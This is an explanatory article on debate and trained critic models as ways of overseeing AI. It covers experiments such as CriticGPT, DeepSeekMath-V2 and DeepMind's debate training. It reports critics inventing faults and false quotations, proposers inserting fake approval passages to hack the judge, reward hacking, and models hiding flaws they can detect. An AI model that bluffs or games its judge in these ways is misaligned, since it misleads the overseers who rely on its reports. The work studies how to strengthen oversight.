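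Later speeches may matter more when the judge can't see the evidence. In a third of the mistakes in Michael and colleagues' human debates, the judge had ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing sides, so the debaters couldn't answer the judge's final reasoning. Rebuttals might also be useful in training, though Elasky and colleagues didn't test this.

Extra text and computing power don't explain the benefit of a critic, at least on code. Elasky and colleagues had two consultants separately write and defend their own answers, which gave the judge more to read but no independent check on either answer. Compared with a single consultant, this raised macro-F1 by 2.1 points for the larger Qwen pair, which could be chance, and lowered it by 5.6 points for the smaller pair.

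### How much depends on the comparison

A commenter on the team's post who had worked on earlier debate experiments argued that macro-F1 might give debate an unfair advantage. Consultancy makes judges accept more answers, and macro-F1 can be lower for a judge who gives one verdict much more often than the other, even when both judges are guessing. Elasky and colleagues calculated that guessing at the same acceptance rates would give debate an advantage of only about one point in the larger Qwen pair. Plain accuracy also rose by 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three pairs that improved.

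The same commenter objected that these debates weren't adversarial, since the critic could agree, and Elasky and colleagues accept this. The results are therefore weak evidence about critics who have to attack every answer or who have learned to win. Another commenter noted that models from the same family may share blind spots, which would limit what a critic can add.

In new results on olympiad mathematics, whether debate appears to help depends on the baseline. With gpt-oss, the judge scored 0.75 after debate and 0.68 after consultancy, but it also scored 0.75 from the answer alone, so debate only undid the harm of hearing the proposer argue unopposed. The critic's opening raised the judge's score from 0.64 to 0.71 in the larger Qwen pair but made no difference in the smaller one.

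A faulty answer key can also make a critic look harmful. In the team's earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, the judge's false-positive rate was 90% with debate and 30% when it saw only the answer. The team blamed the tasks, and a review found problems in 646 of the 1,140. In one, the instructions called for a series of dates that included both the first and last day, but the test passed only programs that returned one day fewer. If the judge accepted a program that followed the instructions, that would have counted as a false positive.

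No other group seems to have repeated the five-pair experiment, and related studies also give mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

Weak judges may do better when the two sides first try to resolve their disagreement. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, this approach beat debate by 6.3 points on average with the weakest judge, but did 2.8 and 3.7 points worse than debate with stronger ones. The paper suggests that stronger judges can learn from the disagreement itself, while weaker ones find it easier to check an agreement.

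### An audit before deployment

With only five pairs, all on tasks with checkable answers, nobody can assume that a critic will help elsewhere. The puzzles were also much harder for the judges than the code, so the critic's advantage is difficult to separate from general differences in ability. In the first version of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues recommend an audit before developers use debate on a new kind of task:

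1. Collect a small sample of answers already known to be right or wrong.
2. Compare the critic's score on them with the judge's score from the answers alone.
3. Run short debates and read the transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

If the critic has no advantage, or the judge only paraphrases it, they expect further rounds of debate to be a waste of money.

A small sample can detect only a large advantage. Even with 119 puzzles, the 95% confidence interval for the Claude pair's gain ran from 6 to 26 points. Reading transcripts is also an unreliable way to tell whether a judge is independent, given how far the larger Qwen judge's recall fell when its critic was wrong. Developers could also test independence more directly by giving the judge objections known to be valid or false and counting how many of each it upholds.

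## How are critic models trained to report real faults and not invented ones?

Developers get the best results when they train critics on a mixture of flawed and sound answers and check the faults a critic names as well as its verdict. If they reward only the verdict, a critic can reject a flawed answer for an invented reason and still receive the full reward. The earliest trained critics received no reward and learned by imitating people.

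### Learning from people's critiques

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained OpenAI's language models to critique summaries, using critiques written by people. The models also learned to predict whether a summary had any flaws and whether a given critique was valid and helpful. The critic always produced an objection, even to a perfect summary, but developers could use these predictions to decide when to ask for a critique and which critiques to throw away.

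People then looked for flaws in summaries of long passages, either alone or with up to eight of the model's critiques. Because people may accept a critique even when it is wrong, some of the summaries contained a flaw that their author had planted. People found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them.

The people who wrote those summaries judged 71% of the objections valid when reviewers had help and 73% when they didn't. But reviewers with help made more objections. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and the percentages imply that invalid ones rose too, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

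The models also seemed to leave some flaws they could detect out of their critiques. Their predictions of whether a summary was flawed identified the better of two summaries more reliably than their critiques did, and Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that this gap shrank in larger models.

### Planted bugs and CriticGPT

OpenAI's best-known critic is CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reviews code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained it in three steps:

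1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They were supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts.
2. The same contractors compared several critiques of the altered code. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated whether each critique caught the planted bug, missed a severe problem, or contained a nitpick or a fake problem. They also gave each critique an overall rating.
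3. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

Training therefore penalized CriticGPT for inventing a bug only if contractors tended to notice invented bugs and mark the critique down. The planted bugs made the contractors' job easier, because they knew of at least one real fault in the code. Contractors agreed with each other more often about whether a critique had caught a planted bug than about its other qualities. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, although this was measured only with an automated evaluation.

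Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more invented ones. To control the balance, McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT write 28 candidate critiques of each answer and chose the one with the highest total:

total = reward model's score + bonus × number of comments

Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the shorter critique wins, 1.2 to 0.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the longer one wins, 1.9 to 1.6. The researchers tried settings that produced an average of two to five comments per critique, and didn't know which setting would be best for training other models.

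CriticGPT reviewed a program that was supposed to open only files in a folder called "/safedir". The program checked whether a file's path began with those characters, and CriticGPT correctly pointed out that files in a folder such as "/safedir2" would also pass. In the same review, it exaggerated the seriousness of some other problems.

For bugs that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's code, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to people's 62.8% of the time and to ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time. They preferred critiques by people working with CriticGPT to those by people alone 60.4% of the time. For planted bugs, they preferred models' critiques to people's more than 80% of the time, and the models caught substantially more of the bugs. CriticGPT produced fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than ChatGPT, but still many more than people did. People working with CriticGPT produced fewer than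 CriticGPT alone but more than people alone.

These preferences don't show that CriticGPT led people to fairer verdicts. In a more direct test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, people who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. A second contractor who saw no critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of flawless-rated answers. The difference is large, but the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and some readers may have believed a false objection. In the other 76% of cases, its objection was too minor to matter much or unconvincing. OpenAI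 acknowledged in its announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing invented problems.

CriticGPT, which is now out of date, reviewed short pieces of code and couldn't look at the other files in a project. The later reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues describe can search all of a project's code and run it. With these abilities, GPT-5 caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms. A critic that can check whether a suspected bug is real doesn't face the same tradeoff between catching bugs and avoiding false alarms that CriticGPT did.

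### When does it pay to object?

An invented reward scheme shows how a judge's mistakes affect what critics learn. Suppose a critic earns 1 if the judge upholds its objection, loses c if the judge dismisses it, and gets 0 for staying silent. Let:

- p be the probability, in the critic's estimate, that the objection is valid
- t be the rate at which the judge upholds valid objections
- f be the rate at which the judge upholds false ones

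The chance that the judge upholds the objection is then:

q = pt + (1 − p)f

The critic can expect to earn q − c(1 − q) by objecting. This is more than 0 when:

q > c / (1 + c)

If c is 1, the critic benefits on average from objecting when q is above 0.5. With a perfect judge (t = 1 and f = 0), q equals p, so the critic objects whenever it puts the probability that the fault is real above 0.5. With a real judge, that threshold can be higher or lower.

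With a stubborn judge (t = 0.5, f = 0.1), an objection that is 80% likely to be valid has q = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42, so the critic does better by withholding it. With a gullible judge (t = 0.9, f = 0.6), an objection that is only 20% likely to be valid has q = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66, so the critic does better by raising it.

Both judges are in fact worse than these examples suggest. The stubborn judge upholds valid objections exactly half the time, so the critic gains nothing on average even from an objection it is certain about. The gullible judge upholds more than half of the false ones, so the critic profits from objections it knows are false. Setting q equal to c/(1 + c) and solving for p gives the lowest probability at which objecting pays:

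p* = (c/(1 + c) − f) / (t − f)

With c = 1, p* is 1 for the stubborn judge and −0.33 for the gullible one.

Developers who know t and f can correct for this by changing the penalty. A penalty of about 0.43 with the stubborn judge, or 3 with the gullible one, would make p* equal to 0.5. But no penalty helps if the judge upholds valid and false objections equally often, because the critic's reward then doesn't depend on whether the fault is real. The calculation also assumes that t and f stay the same during training, but the critic may learn which false objections the judge tends to believe.

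A better approach is to widen the gap between t and f by making objections easier to check. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) requires every critique to include a "witness", which is evidence the judge can check within a fixed budget, such as a counterexample or a failing test. A critique counts as valid only if the judge upholds the witness. Critics may also object that the question is faulty, or that the answer leaves out steps the judge would need to check it. A critic that can't find a witness has to stay silent even when its suspicion is right, so some real faults probably go unreported.

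A larger penalty for false objections has the same drawback. In all five pairs of models that Elasky and colleagues tested, critics with no special training accepted wrong answers more often than they invented faults in right ones. When these critics wrongly agreed, they had usually adopted the proposer's framing of the problem instead of checking it. Punishing them for objecting would have discouraged invented faults but encouraged wrong agreement, which was already the more common mistake.

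### Checking the reasons as well as the verdict

When the right verdict is already known, developers can reward the critic for reaching it, as Kenton and colleagues did in a side experiment. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a critic of programming agents this way. The critic receives 1 if it accepts code that passes its tests or rejects code that fails them, and −1 otherwise. This reward discourages false objections to sound code. But when code fails its tests, the critic receives 1 for rejecting it even if the fault it reports is invented.

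The Chinese company DeepSeek ran into this problem when it trained a critic of mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, had the critic list a proof's faults and then give it 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians had already scored the same proofs. If the critic's score was s′ and the experts' score was s, the reward was:

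R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

Suppose a proof fails because step 7 divides by a number that could be zero. A critic scores the proof 0 but blames step 3, which is correct. Its score matches the experts', so it earns the full reward of 1 even though its objection is false.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, which they call a meta-verifier, to judge the critique. It checks whether the faults exist and whether they justify the score. Experts had graded a set of critiques on these points, and the meta-verifier learned to predict their grades. The critic's new reward multiplied everything together:

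R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

R_format is 1 if the critique has the required layout and 0 if not, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade. The critic that reported a fault in step 3 would now get an R_meta of 0 and therefore no reward. Checking the faults a critic reports is also easier than searching the whole proof for faults.

After this change, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before, so measuring score accuracy alone would have missed the improvement. However, the meta-verifier produced both quality figures, and the critic was trained to get high ratings from it. Some of the rise could therefore come from critiques that get higher ratings without being more accurate. The multiplication also does little to make critiques more complete, since a critic that names one fatal flaw and overlooks another may still earn the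 full reward.

The proposer learned to criticise its own proofs under a similar rule. The proof counted for 76% of its reward and its self-critique for 24%. A proposer with a fatally flawed proof earned 0.24 for reporting the flaw and explaining it correctly, and nothing for rating the proof perfect. Before this training, the model tended to rate its own proofs correct even when the separate critic could easily find flaws in them.

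Once the critic was good enough, Shao and colleagues used it to label new proofs for its own further training. The critic reviewed each proof many times, and several runs of the meta-verifier voted on every critique that reported a fault. If enough of the critiques with the lowest score were upheld, the proof received that score. If none of the reported faults were upheld, it received a score of 1. The researchers sent the remaining proofs to human experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely. Spot checks found that the labels agreed well with experts' opinions, but if the critic and the meta-verifier made the same mistake, it would have gone straight into the training data.

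### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Later work with human labels confirms that correct verdicts often come with poor reasons. For *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), Kong, Wu and colleagues collected 888 proofs by language models, and experts marked the errors in each one. Other models then reviewed the proofs. The last column of the table counts a rejection only if the reviewing model's reasons also matched the experts' analysis.

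| Critic | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

GPT-5.5 gave inadequate reasons for about a quarter of its correct rejections of flawed proofs, compared with about 8% for Claude. Claude objected much less often, so it missed most of the flawed proofs, but it also rejected only 3.6% of the sound ones, while GPT-5.5 rejected 21.1%.

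GPT-5.5's false objections were mostly exaggerations. Kong and colleagues examined 95 sound proofs that it had rejected and found that it had been too strict in 94. It treated conventional omissions, equivalent wordings or harmless choices of notation as serious errors. A judge who checked only whether the omission was real would have upheld many of these objections.

Kong and colleagues then trained their own critic, starting from the model Intern-S2-Preview-35B, and tested each version on 94 proofs that it hadn't seen.

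| Version of the critic | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the verdict alone | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| The same, with more expert-labelled proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| The same, with repaired proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| The same, accepting only if eight reviews all accept | 79.4% | 85.0% |

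Rewarding the reasons seems to have helped, but the five-point gain amounts to only a few proofs and could be due to chance. The mix of sound and flawed proofs made a bigger difference. The extra expert-labelled proofs were mostly flawed, and training on them made the critic reject 43% of sound proofs. To restore the balance, Kong and colleagues had models repair about 1,200 flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, then added the repaired proofs to the training data. The critic then accepted 81% of the sound proofs and still rejected 77% of the flawed ones.

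Requiring eight favourable reviews instead of one only reduced the share of sound proofs the critic accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%. If the reviews had been independent, only about 19% would have passed all eight, so the critic must have objected to much the same sound proofs every time. Repeating the review helped it find flaws it sometimes overlooked, but averaging more reviews probably wouldn't remove its false objections.

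### Judging a critique by what it fixes

Another way to reward a critic is to let the proposer revise its answer after reading the critique, then check whether the new answer is right. The critic doesn't need to imitate anyone, and a useless objection should earn less than a useful one. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that this reward works poorly on its own, and that its exact form determines which mistake the critic makes.

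Rewarding the critic for every right revision, or for any improvement on the original answer, made it too cautious. It seldom damaged right answers but didn't get much better at correcting wrong ones. Another scheme gave a reward of 1 when a wrong answer became right, 0.2 when a right answer stayed right and 0 when the revision was wrong. This made the critic too aggressive, so it corrected more wrong answers but kept talking the proposer out of right ones. In every case, the critic got better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind.

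Xi and colleagues fixed this by training the critic in two stages. In the first, they rewarded it only for judging correctly whether the original answer was right. In the second, they mainly rewarded correct revisions, with a smaller reward for correct judgments and a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage critic. The table shows results on competition mathematics, with the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as both proposer and critic.

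| Training of the critic | Critic's verdict correct | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | – | 36.9% |
| Imitation of written critiques | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| Reward for revisions only (a method called CTRL) | 69.3% | 46.1% |
| Two stages | 82.8% | 48.6% |

The two-stage critic's verdicts were far more accurate, but this improved the final answers only modestly. Neither column shows whether the critic named the real fault, and a critic can get credit when a revision improves for reasons unrelated to its critique.

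Several methods from 2026 try to remove this kind of undeserved credit. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) keeps a critique for training only if the revision is right and the critique passes a separate check for relevance and usefulness. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) has the model revise its answer several times after the same critique and bases the reward on how many revisions are right, so a single lucky revision counts for less. Part of the reason for this design is that critics often reach the right verdict through faulty steps. *ReCrit* (2026) separates four cases, according to whether the answer was right or wrong before and after revision, so that training can discourage turning right answers into wrong ones as well as encourage the reverse.

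Of these, only the relevance check evaluates the critique itself, so the other two can still reward an invented fault if it makes the proposer more careful.

Developers can also return to planted faults, which no longer require human labour. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) trains a small critic, Qwen3-4B, to detect answers that misquote a table. Some of its training examples come from a program that inserts four types of error by rule, and a larger model labelled the rest. The critic answers only true or false, so it can raise a false alarm but can't invent the details of a fault.

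### How often are code reviewers right?

A critic's precision is the share of its objections that are valid, and its recall is the share of real faults it finds. To calculate either, researchers need a list of the real faults. In tests of code reviewers, this list usually comes from human reviewers or from bugs fixed later.

Many reviewers still miss most of the faults on these lists. In *SWE-PRBench* (2026), none of eight models found more than 31% of the issues that people had raised. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) uses 584 known defects. The best systems found about 33% of them, and Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. The benchmark measures precision separately, as the share of comments a programmer could usefully act on.

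*OpenCodeReview* (2026) and *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) report both precision and recall:

| Test and reviewer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| *OpenCodeReview*: its own system, various models | 25–38% | 12–20% |
| *OpenCodeReview*: Claude Code with Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max | 7–8% | 23–29% |
| *OpenCodeReview*: Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 16% | 13% |
| *From Static to Dynamic*: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58% | 63% |
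| *From Static to Dynamic*: GPT-5.2 | 62% | 56% |
| *From Static to Dynamic*: Kimi K2 | 49% | 35% |

The two tests use different lists and tasks, so their figures can't be compared. In the first test, about one in 13 comments matched a listed issue for the version of Claude Code that made the most comments, compared with one in three or four for *OpenCodeReview*'s own system.

That system's filter checks each comment against the changed code and deletes it only if the code directly contradicts it. The filter keeps comments that depend on something elsewhere in the project, even if it can't confirm them. This rule makes sense when the source is the code under review, because a comment that misdescribes the code must be false. It would be a bad rule for the misprinted brochure, where the critic's correct objection contradicts the source.

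Asking a critic to look again can make its critiques worse. *CR-Bench* (2026) found that having a reviewer repeatedly reflect on its own work raised recall but added a lot of noise, especially with the small model GPT-5-mini.

### When the list of faults is incomplete

When a critic's objections are scored against a list of known faults, a real fault missing from the list counts as a false objection. Suppose a critic makes ten comments and six are right, but only three of those six are on the list. Its measured precision is 30% instead of 60%. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) has the same problem with mathematical proofs, because it counts a reported error as false if it matches no annotated error. It reports the number of these false errors per proof, alongside the share of flawed proofs in which the critic found every annotated error.

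*CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) shows that such lists can be far from complete. Its list covers 50 proposed code changes, and reviewers found more real issues each time they rechecked the same changes. The list also lacked 41 concerns that at least three automated reviewers had raised independently.

Zhang and colleagues judge automated reviewers' comments by how programmers respond to them. A comment counts as useful if the programmer who proposed the change revises the code in response, and as a false alarm if the programmer ignores it. A small model, GPT-5 Nano, matches comments to later edits. The data cover more than 500,000 proposed changes and 18 automated reviewers. Over half of the proposed changes showed no human activity after the review, so the researchers exclude those by default.

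Experts agreed with 85.6% of the matches they checked. When other experts read 150 comments without knowing how the authors had responded, they judged 60.7% to be real issues. Rankings of 11 reviewers by precision were similar whether based on the experts' assessments or the authors' responses (a correlation of 0.69).

OpenAI reports the same kind of figure for its own reviewer. The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes that OpenAI's Codex agent writes without human help. According to Trębacz and colleagues, code authors made changes after 46% of those comments, and after 53% of comments on human-written code.

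Neither figure exactly measures the share of objections that are valid. A busy programmer may ignore a real bug, or act on a false objection because it sounds plausible. Trębacz and colleagues found that even experienced engineers had trouble judging comments on code they didn't maintain. One member of the team spent an hour on a comment about their own code before realising that the reviewer was right. A critic trained on code authors' responses might learn to suggest easy changes that nobody objects to. These data are even less reliable for measuring recall, because they omit bugs that neither the reviewer nor the author notices.

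Tests also need answers with no faults, and these are hard to find. *MMPCBench* (2026), which tests whether models detect flawed questions about images, added a set of sound questions to measure false alarms. Some questions marked as correct in the original datasets were ambiguous or contradictory, so the test kept only those that two independent checks found sound. Without those checks, it would have counted a critic's correct report of an ambiguity as a false alarm.

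## What happens when a critic is rewarded for winning over the judge?

A critic rewarded for winning over the judge learns to object to almost everything, including correct answers, and invents faults if the judge tends to believe them. Training against such a critic can still improve the proposer's answers. Kenton and colleagues saw both effects in their 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind, in which one model learned to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions.

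The researchers wanted to know whether a critic could reduce reward hacking, in which a model learns to score highly without doing the task well. When a judge gives the scores, this is the same as judge hacking.

### One model in both roles

The model in training was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge solved about 66% of them on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, so for most of the experiment the judge was evaluating a model that was better than it at solving these problems.

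A debate had three steps:

1. The proposer reasoned in private, then wrote a solution ending in a final answer.
2. The critic read the solution, reasoned in private and wrote a short critique.
3. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right.

The proposer's reward was its share of the votes, r, and the critic's was the rest, 1 − r, so any gain for one was an equal loss for the other.

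Suppose the proposer's answer is right. If the critic confirms it and all eight votes go to the proposer, the critic earns 0. If the critic invents a fault and sways a single vote, it earns 0.125. If the invention sways nobody, the critic earns 0, the same as for telling the truth. In general, what the critic gains by objecting is:

gain = r after a confirmation − r after an objection

The gain is negative only if the objection makes the judge think better of the answer. Whether the objection is true affects the gain only if the judge can tell. A false objection carries no separate penalty, as if c were set to 0 in the invented reward scheme for critics described earlier.

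A single model, with one set of weights, played both roles. For each problem, the training software picked one turn at random and generated everything before it once. It then generated several versions of that turn, continued the exchange from each version to the end, and trained the model only on those versions of the turn. Each role therefore received about half the training.

### With and without a critic

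Kenton and colleagues compared this with two ways of training the proposer alone. In one, the judge voted on the solution without hearing a critic. In the other, the reward came from the true answers, which shows roughly how well a perfect judge would have done.

| Source of the proposer's reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% |
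| The true answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers, which is only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% chance that debate really had the higher peak, but warn that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

The results after the peak matter more, because on a task with no known answers, developers can't tell when accuracy peaks and stop training there. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's MCC declined steadily. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak and MCC held up for much longer.

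Solutions written without a critic began to include passages written as if the judge or an opponent were approving the work. About 90% of solutions had such passages 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

One of these solutions was to a problem about a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile. The boss adds nine letters to the pile during the day, in order, and a colleague knows only that the secretary typed the eighth before lunch. The question was how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The model counted 2⁷ = 128, since each of the first seven letters is either still on the pile or not, and assumed that the ninth letter is always typed first. But the secretary may already have typed the ninth letter, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters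 remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, and summing over all possible piles gives 704. The judge repeated the model's argument and accepted 128, although a critic could have pointed out the mistake in one sentence.

Some of the benefit of debate may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs to keep the two roles stable, and only half the training went to the proposer. Slower training alone might delay judge hacking, although it wouldn't obviously raise the peak. Two other attempts to protect the judge failed. When the judge compared two solutions side by side, the proposer learned to exploit it faster than before, and making the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered accuracy.

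### How the critic behaved

Early in training, the critic often conceded that an answer was right. By the end it rarely did, and it behaved the same way under either of two prompts. One prompt told it to act as an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions and never misleads the judge. The other told it to give the strongest evidence against the solution or, if it found no fault, to point out the step most worth checking.

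Models kept following instructions to mislead only when doing so helped them earn reward. Kenton and colleagues told some proposers to give convincing wrong answers. They learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as the other proposers, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win. But a critic told to mislead a weakened version of the judge was still inventing errors late in training.

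With the standard judge, late critiques mostly took two forms. Some correctly pointed out steps the proposer had skipped or claims it hadn't justified, and these often persuaded the judge. Others quibbled about the problem's wording, such as whether the numbers could be complex. These occasionally won a vote or two but seldom a majority. A solution can skip a step and still reach the right answer, so some of the objections the judge upheld may have been true but irrelevant to the verdict.

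One critique from 65% of the way through training shows the critic working as intended. The proposer had to find the smallest product of two expressions that add to 8. If one of them is E, the product is E(8 − E), which is smallest when E is as far from 4 as possible. The proposer showed that E can't be below about 3.62, assumed that it could equal 3.62, and got a product of about 15.86. In fewer than 100 words, the critic objected that E can't take that value. The critic was right, since E never falls below about 3.81 and the smallest product is about 15.97. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the answer, but didn't find the correct one itself.

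In another debate, the critic bluffed about a correct solution. The problem involved a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed number. The critic claimed that the proposer had contradicted itself when it ruled out x = 1. The judge dismissed the objection because x = 1 gives the terms 0, 1 and 2/3, and multiplying 0 by a number can't give 1. Kenton and colleagues chose these debates as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often the judge got such cases right.

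In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues argue that it doesn't much matter if the critic lies, because developers would use only the proposer's first answer and want it to survive the strongest possible attack. They compare the critic to a highly motivated lawyer who argues the case whatever the truth. But the critic shares its weights with the proposer, so training that rewards the critic for misleading a judge also rewards the model developers would deploy. It is unknown whether a habit of misleading judges would carry over to other situations, and Kenton and colleagues leave the effect of debate training on deception to future work.

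### What a word limit costs

In preliminary runs with no length limit, the critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Longer critiques tended to persuade the judge whether or not they were right. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited the visible critique to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized the critic for each extra word. The critic's private reasoning still had no length limit. They think training with debate will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

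The critic became more aggressive even with only 150 words. It used bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate, although the proposer's accuracy held up.

On these problems, runs with all three word limits had similar peak accuracy, so the proposer seems to have learned about as much from 50-word critiques as from 150-word ones. Contest solutions often fail at a single step, which a critic can name in a sentence or two.

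Other faults take longer to explain. Suppose a program loses data only when two of its functions run in an unusual order. The critic has to describe both functions, the order, and what goes wrong. In 50 words it may fit the conclusion but not the evidence, and the judge then can't tell the critique from a bluff. A limit that protects the proposer from false objections can therefore lead the judge to dismiss a valid one. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. Their runs can't show how many subtle errors a longer critique would have exposed, because critics with unlimited space won by exploiting the judge.

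A word limit also has no effect on whether an objection is true, since a critic needs very few words to invent a quotation.

### A weaker judge and a right of reply

Critics invented quotations when the judge was less able to check them. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, which left it with little chance of solving the problems itself. The critic then relied mostly on bluffs. It attributed things to the proposer that weren't in the solution, or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. The judge could have looked for the quotations in the solution, but the critic swayed it easily. The critic's valid objections were nearly all about copying mistakes.

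Letting the proposer reply to the critique helped when the judge was weakened. MCC and accuracy held up best with a reply, less well with a critique alone, and worst with no critic. With a reply, the weakened judge produced a proposer nearly as accurate as the standard judge did without one. In preliminary tests, a reply gave the standard judge no advantage. Similarly, later speeches added little in the debates Elasky and colleagues ran between untrained models.

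In one of these debates, the critic told the judge to look carefully at a calculation but named no mistake in it. The proposer replied that the calculation was standard and correct, and the judge accepted this in a few sentences. But proposers also learned to write in capitals and bold type and to accuse the critic of misrepresenting them, so their replies may have worked partly by matching the critic's pressure, and not only by correcting its mistakes.

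### Convincing a judge of the truth

A critic trained on the judge's votes might object falsely because it can't tell right answers from wrong ones, or because it isn't rewarded for telling them apart. Kenton and colleagues examined this by training the critic with the true answers while keeping a separate proposer fixed. In one version, the critic was rewarded for its own verdict on the solution. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well, so it could tell many right answers from wrong ones.

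In the other version, the critic was rewarded when the judge reached the right verdict. It had to support the proposer's right answers and refute the wrong ones, so it had no reason to bluff. Its reward rose slowly. The learning curves aren't directly comparable because the two rewards measure different things, but they suggest that recognising an error is easier to learn than convincing a judge of it.

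Kenton and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The judge's votes may be too noisy for the critic to learn which arguments work, or the judge may not revise its first verdict when it should. Taking more votes could reduce the noise, but a judge that doesn't revise its verdicts would keep dismissing valid objections, even from a critic rewarded only for honesty.

The judge's task may also have made persuasion harder. The judge had to rule only on the final answer, so even if it accepted that the working contained a flaw, it might still have had to solve the problem itself.

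### Why accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a similar experiment that Wells and colleagues ran in 2026. That experiment used Qwen3-30B-A3B as both proposer and critic on MATH, a set of contest problems, with a weaker model as judge. The proposer became more accurate during training, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. It condemned solutions in harsh, emotive terms whether or not they were correct, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. Using a stronger judge slowed this down but did not prevent it.

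These results seem to conflict, since one experiment found that debate reduced judge hacking and the other found that debate made it worse. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to the models and problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems, so they think Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues' own model started with harder problems and had more to learn as both proposer and critic.

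The debate rules probably mattered too. Kenton and colleagues saw the same kind of hacking until they imposed word limits, so the two groups agree on how an unrestricted critic behaves. The critic also spoke last in both versions of Wells and colleagues' debate. In the longer version, it sometimes agreed with the solution at first, then condemned it in its final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. When Kenton and colleagues added a third turn, they gave it to the proposer.

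A proposer can keep improving while the judge gets worse. Suppose half the answers are right, and the judge at first accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Once the critic learns to exploit the judge, the judge accepts only 20% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones.

| | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 30% | 0.61 |
| After | 20% | 5% | 0.23 |

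The judge now makes many more unfair rulings, but a right answer still earns more on average than a wrong one. Training that compares several answers to the same problem will therefore still favour the right ones, but less reliably, because the difference in average reward has shrunk from 0.60 to 0.15. If the critic wins every time, the difference disappears and the proposer can learn nothing from the judge. This may be why accuracy collapsed in the runs without word limits.

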